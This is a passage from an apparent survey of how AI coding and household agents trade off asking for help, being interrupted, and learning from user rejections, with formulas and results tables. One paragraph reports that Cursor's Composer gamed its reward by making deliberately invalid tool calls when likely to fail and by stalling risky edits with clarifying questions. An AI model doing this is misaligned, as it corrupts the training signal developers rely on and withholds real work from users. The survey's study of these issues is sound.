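None of these costs is a human intervention. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* by limiting how often an agent asks for help. Their agent does household tasks in a text-based simulation where instructions can be ambiguous and people sometimes move the objects. At each step, a separate helper policy decides whether the agent acts alone or a stronger system chooses the action. This system is a better language model or a search over possible actions, not a person.

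A successful task earns 1, and each request costs $r$. The value of a state is therefore

$$V(s) = S(s) - r\,M(s),$$

where $S$ is the expected success and $M$ the expected number of requests from that state onwards, both discounted. The price $r$ is a Lagrange multiplier. The helper should ask when

$$\text{added probability of success} > r \times \text{added requests}.$$

With a penalty of 0.1 per request, the agent should ask for help when doing so raises its chance of success by 15 percentage points and adds only one request. If it would soon get stuck again and need a second request for the same gain, it should carry on alone.

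Min and colleagues first run the agent with help arriving at random, at rates from 0 to 100%, and record how often each state leads to each other state. They also train a model to estimate the probability of success. Using these frequencies and estimates, they can compute the best policy for any penalty per request in minutes, without running the agent again. They adjust the penalty until the expected number of requests fits the budget, then train a language model to imitate the resulting decisions. This method reuses the same data for every budget, while deep reinforcement learning with learned multipliers needs new episodes each time the penalty changes.

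The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter language model that acts as the agent and gets help from a better-trained version of itself. In the harder tasks, hints are ambiguous and objects may have moved.

| When the agent gets help | Success, harder tasks | Requests per task | Success, pick-and-place | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 0 | 35.0% | 0 |
| Every step | 67.5% | 7.8 | 60.0% | 4.6 |
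| Random, 10% of steps | 47.5% | 1.1 | 37.5% | 0.6 |
| Hardest 30% of states | 42.5% | 1.8 | 57.5% | 3.2 |
| Trained helper, high price | 47.5% | 0.4 | 47.5% | 1.2 |
| Trained helper, medium price | 62.5% | 1.0 | 60.0% | 1.6 |
| Trained helper, low price | 60.0% | 2.2 | 64.9% | 2.9 |

With the medium penalty for requesting help, an agent that made one request per task succeeded on the harder tasks nearly as often as one that had help at every step. Asking whenever a state looked difficult worked worse than asking at random, because help briefly made the situation easier, the agent took over and got into difficulty again, and the cycle repeated without progress.

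Each test had only 40 tasks, so the difference between 62.5% and 67.5% is two tasks. Even the larger lead over random help, 25 successes to 19 with about the same number of requests, could be due to chance. The calculation also underestimated how often the agent would ask for help when the price was low. It predicted 1.1 requests per task and the agent made 2.2, so an operator who had set the price to meet a budget of 1.1 would have used twice that.

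The helper did better when it learned from every recorded state, including states that the best policy would rarely reach. When Min and colleagues trained it only on states along the best path, success on the harder test tasks at the medium price fell from 63% to 50%.

### Asking for help and being stopped

A request for help comes before a possible mistake, and a stop usually comes after the agent has begun to make one. If an operator assigns the same cost to both, the agent may do better by guessing. Suppose an agent will misread an instruction with probability $q$ unless it asks. A correct result earns 1, a wrong one earns nothing and makes the user stop the agent, and a question costs $k$ times as much as a stop. With a multiplier $\lambda$, asking is worth $1 - \lambda k$ and guessing is worth $(1-q) - \lambda q$, so the agent should ask when

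$$q > \frac{\lambda k}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 4$ and equal costs for a question and a stop, the agent asks only if its chance of being wrong is above 80%. If a question costs a tenth as much as a stop, the threshold falls to 8%. Tightening a limit shared by questions and stops raises the multiplier, which pushes the equal-cost threshold towards 100% and makes the agent even less likely to ask. The operator can avoid this by giving questions their own cost and limit, which a CMDP allows. If questions were free, the agent would ask too often, because any doubt would be enough to prompt a question.

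Data from real use also suggest treating the two separately. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

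Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than dissatisfaction. According to Claude's own classification of the interruptions, the user had received enough help to continue alone in 7% of cases, wanted to take the next step in another 7%, and had changed the requirements in 5%. A cost of 1 for every interruption would penalise the agent in all of these cases.

Interruption rates also depend on the supervisor's experience. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise, with new users more often approving each action in advance and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If interruptions were the only cost, an agent could therefore seem to get worse because its users had become more experienced.

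*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of programmers' conversations with coding agents, makes finer distinctions that a cost could use. It separates corrections, rejections of finished work, reports of failed fixes, and interruptions from one another and from the agent's own questions. In one case, a user asked for a change to a text file and the agent began installing software instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

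### Users' reactions as training signals

At least one developer has reported training on users' rejections. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses them to train Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If $p$ is the probability of acceptance, showing a suggestion is worth

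$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

This is a fixed penalty, with no limit on the total number of rejections. If every suggestion had a 30% chance of acceptance, the model would show them all and users would reject 70%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Like CPO, the training needs data from the current policy. Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day, so it could release each new version and collect the data for the next update in 1.5 to 2 hours. Few robot operators could collect interventions nearly that fast.

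How a program detects rejection also matters. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this kind of training that records a rejection if the user doesn't accept within 10 seconds or makes another edit. It therefore records a rejection even when a user just takes 11 seconds to read a good suggestion.

Tab only makes suggestions, but Cursor has also trained a coding agent, Composer, on its users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, reported in March 2026 that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, users of the new one sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits.

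Composer, a deployed product, also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. Training at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the agent learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. The developers fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples. In another case, the agent put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for asking or for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed and changed the reward; otherwise, edits would have become much rarer.

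Jackson and colleagues don't specify whether stopping the agent counts against it, and they describe a single reward without a separate cost or limit. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) likewise trained coding agents on users' written feedback and behaviour, and reported gains on five internal benchmarks, including one of 13.3 percentage points. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions, but doesn't report using interruptions as a training cost. No developer appears to have reported training a deployed agent under a limit on interventions, with CPO or any other method.

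Corrections can be useful without being converted into a cost. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) uses examples of interventions to train a separate monitor for coding agents. The monitor allows an action, redirects the agent with a suggestion, or pauses it to ask the user for missing information or permission. VibeTrace, the system in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), turns a correction into a written instruction. After a user changed the visual design of one project, VibeTrace recorded that the agent should confirm the style before building anything, and the agent did so on the next similar project. Unlike a penalty of 1, the instruction specifies what the agent should do differently, and the user can read it.

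Cursor also reduces interruptions to users without retraining the agent. In its Auto-review mode, a classifier blocks risky actions and explains why, and the agent can often continue in a safer way. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in this mode. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked, but that figure counts actions rather than chats, so comparing the two doesn't show how much interruptions fell.
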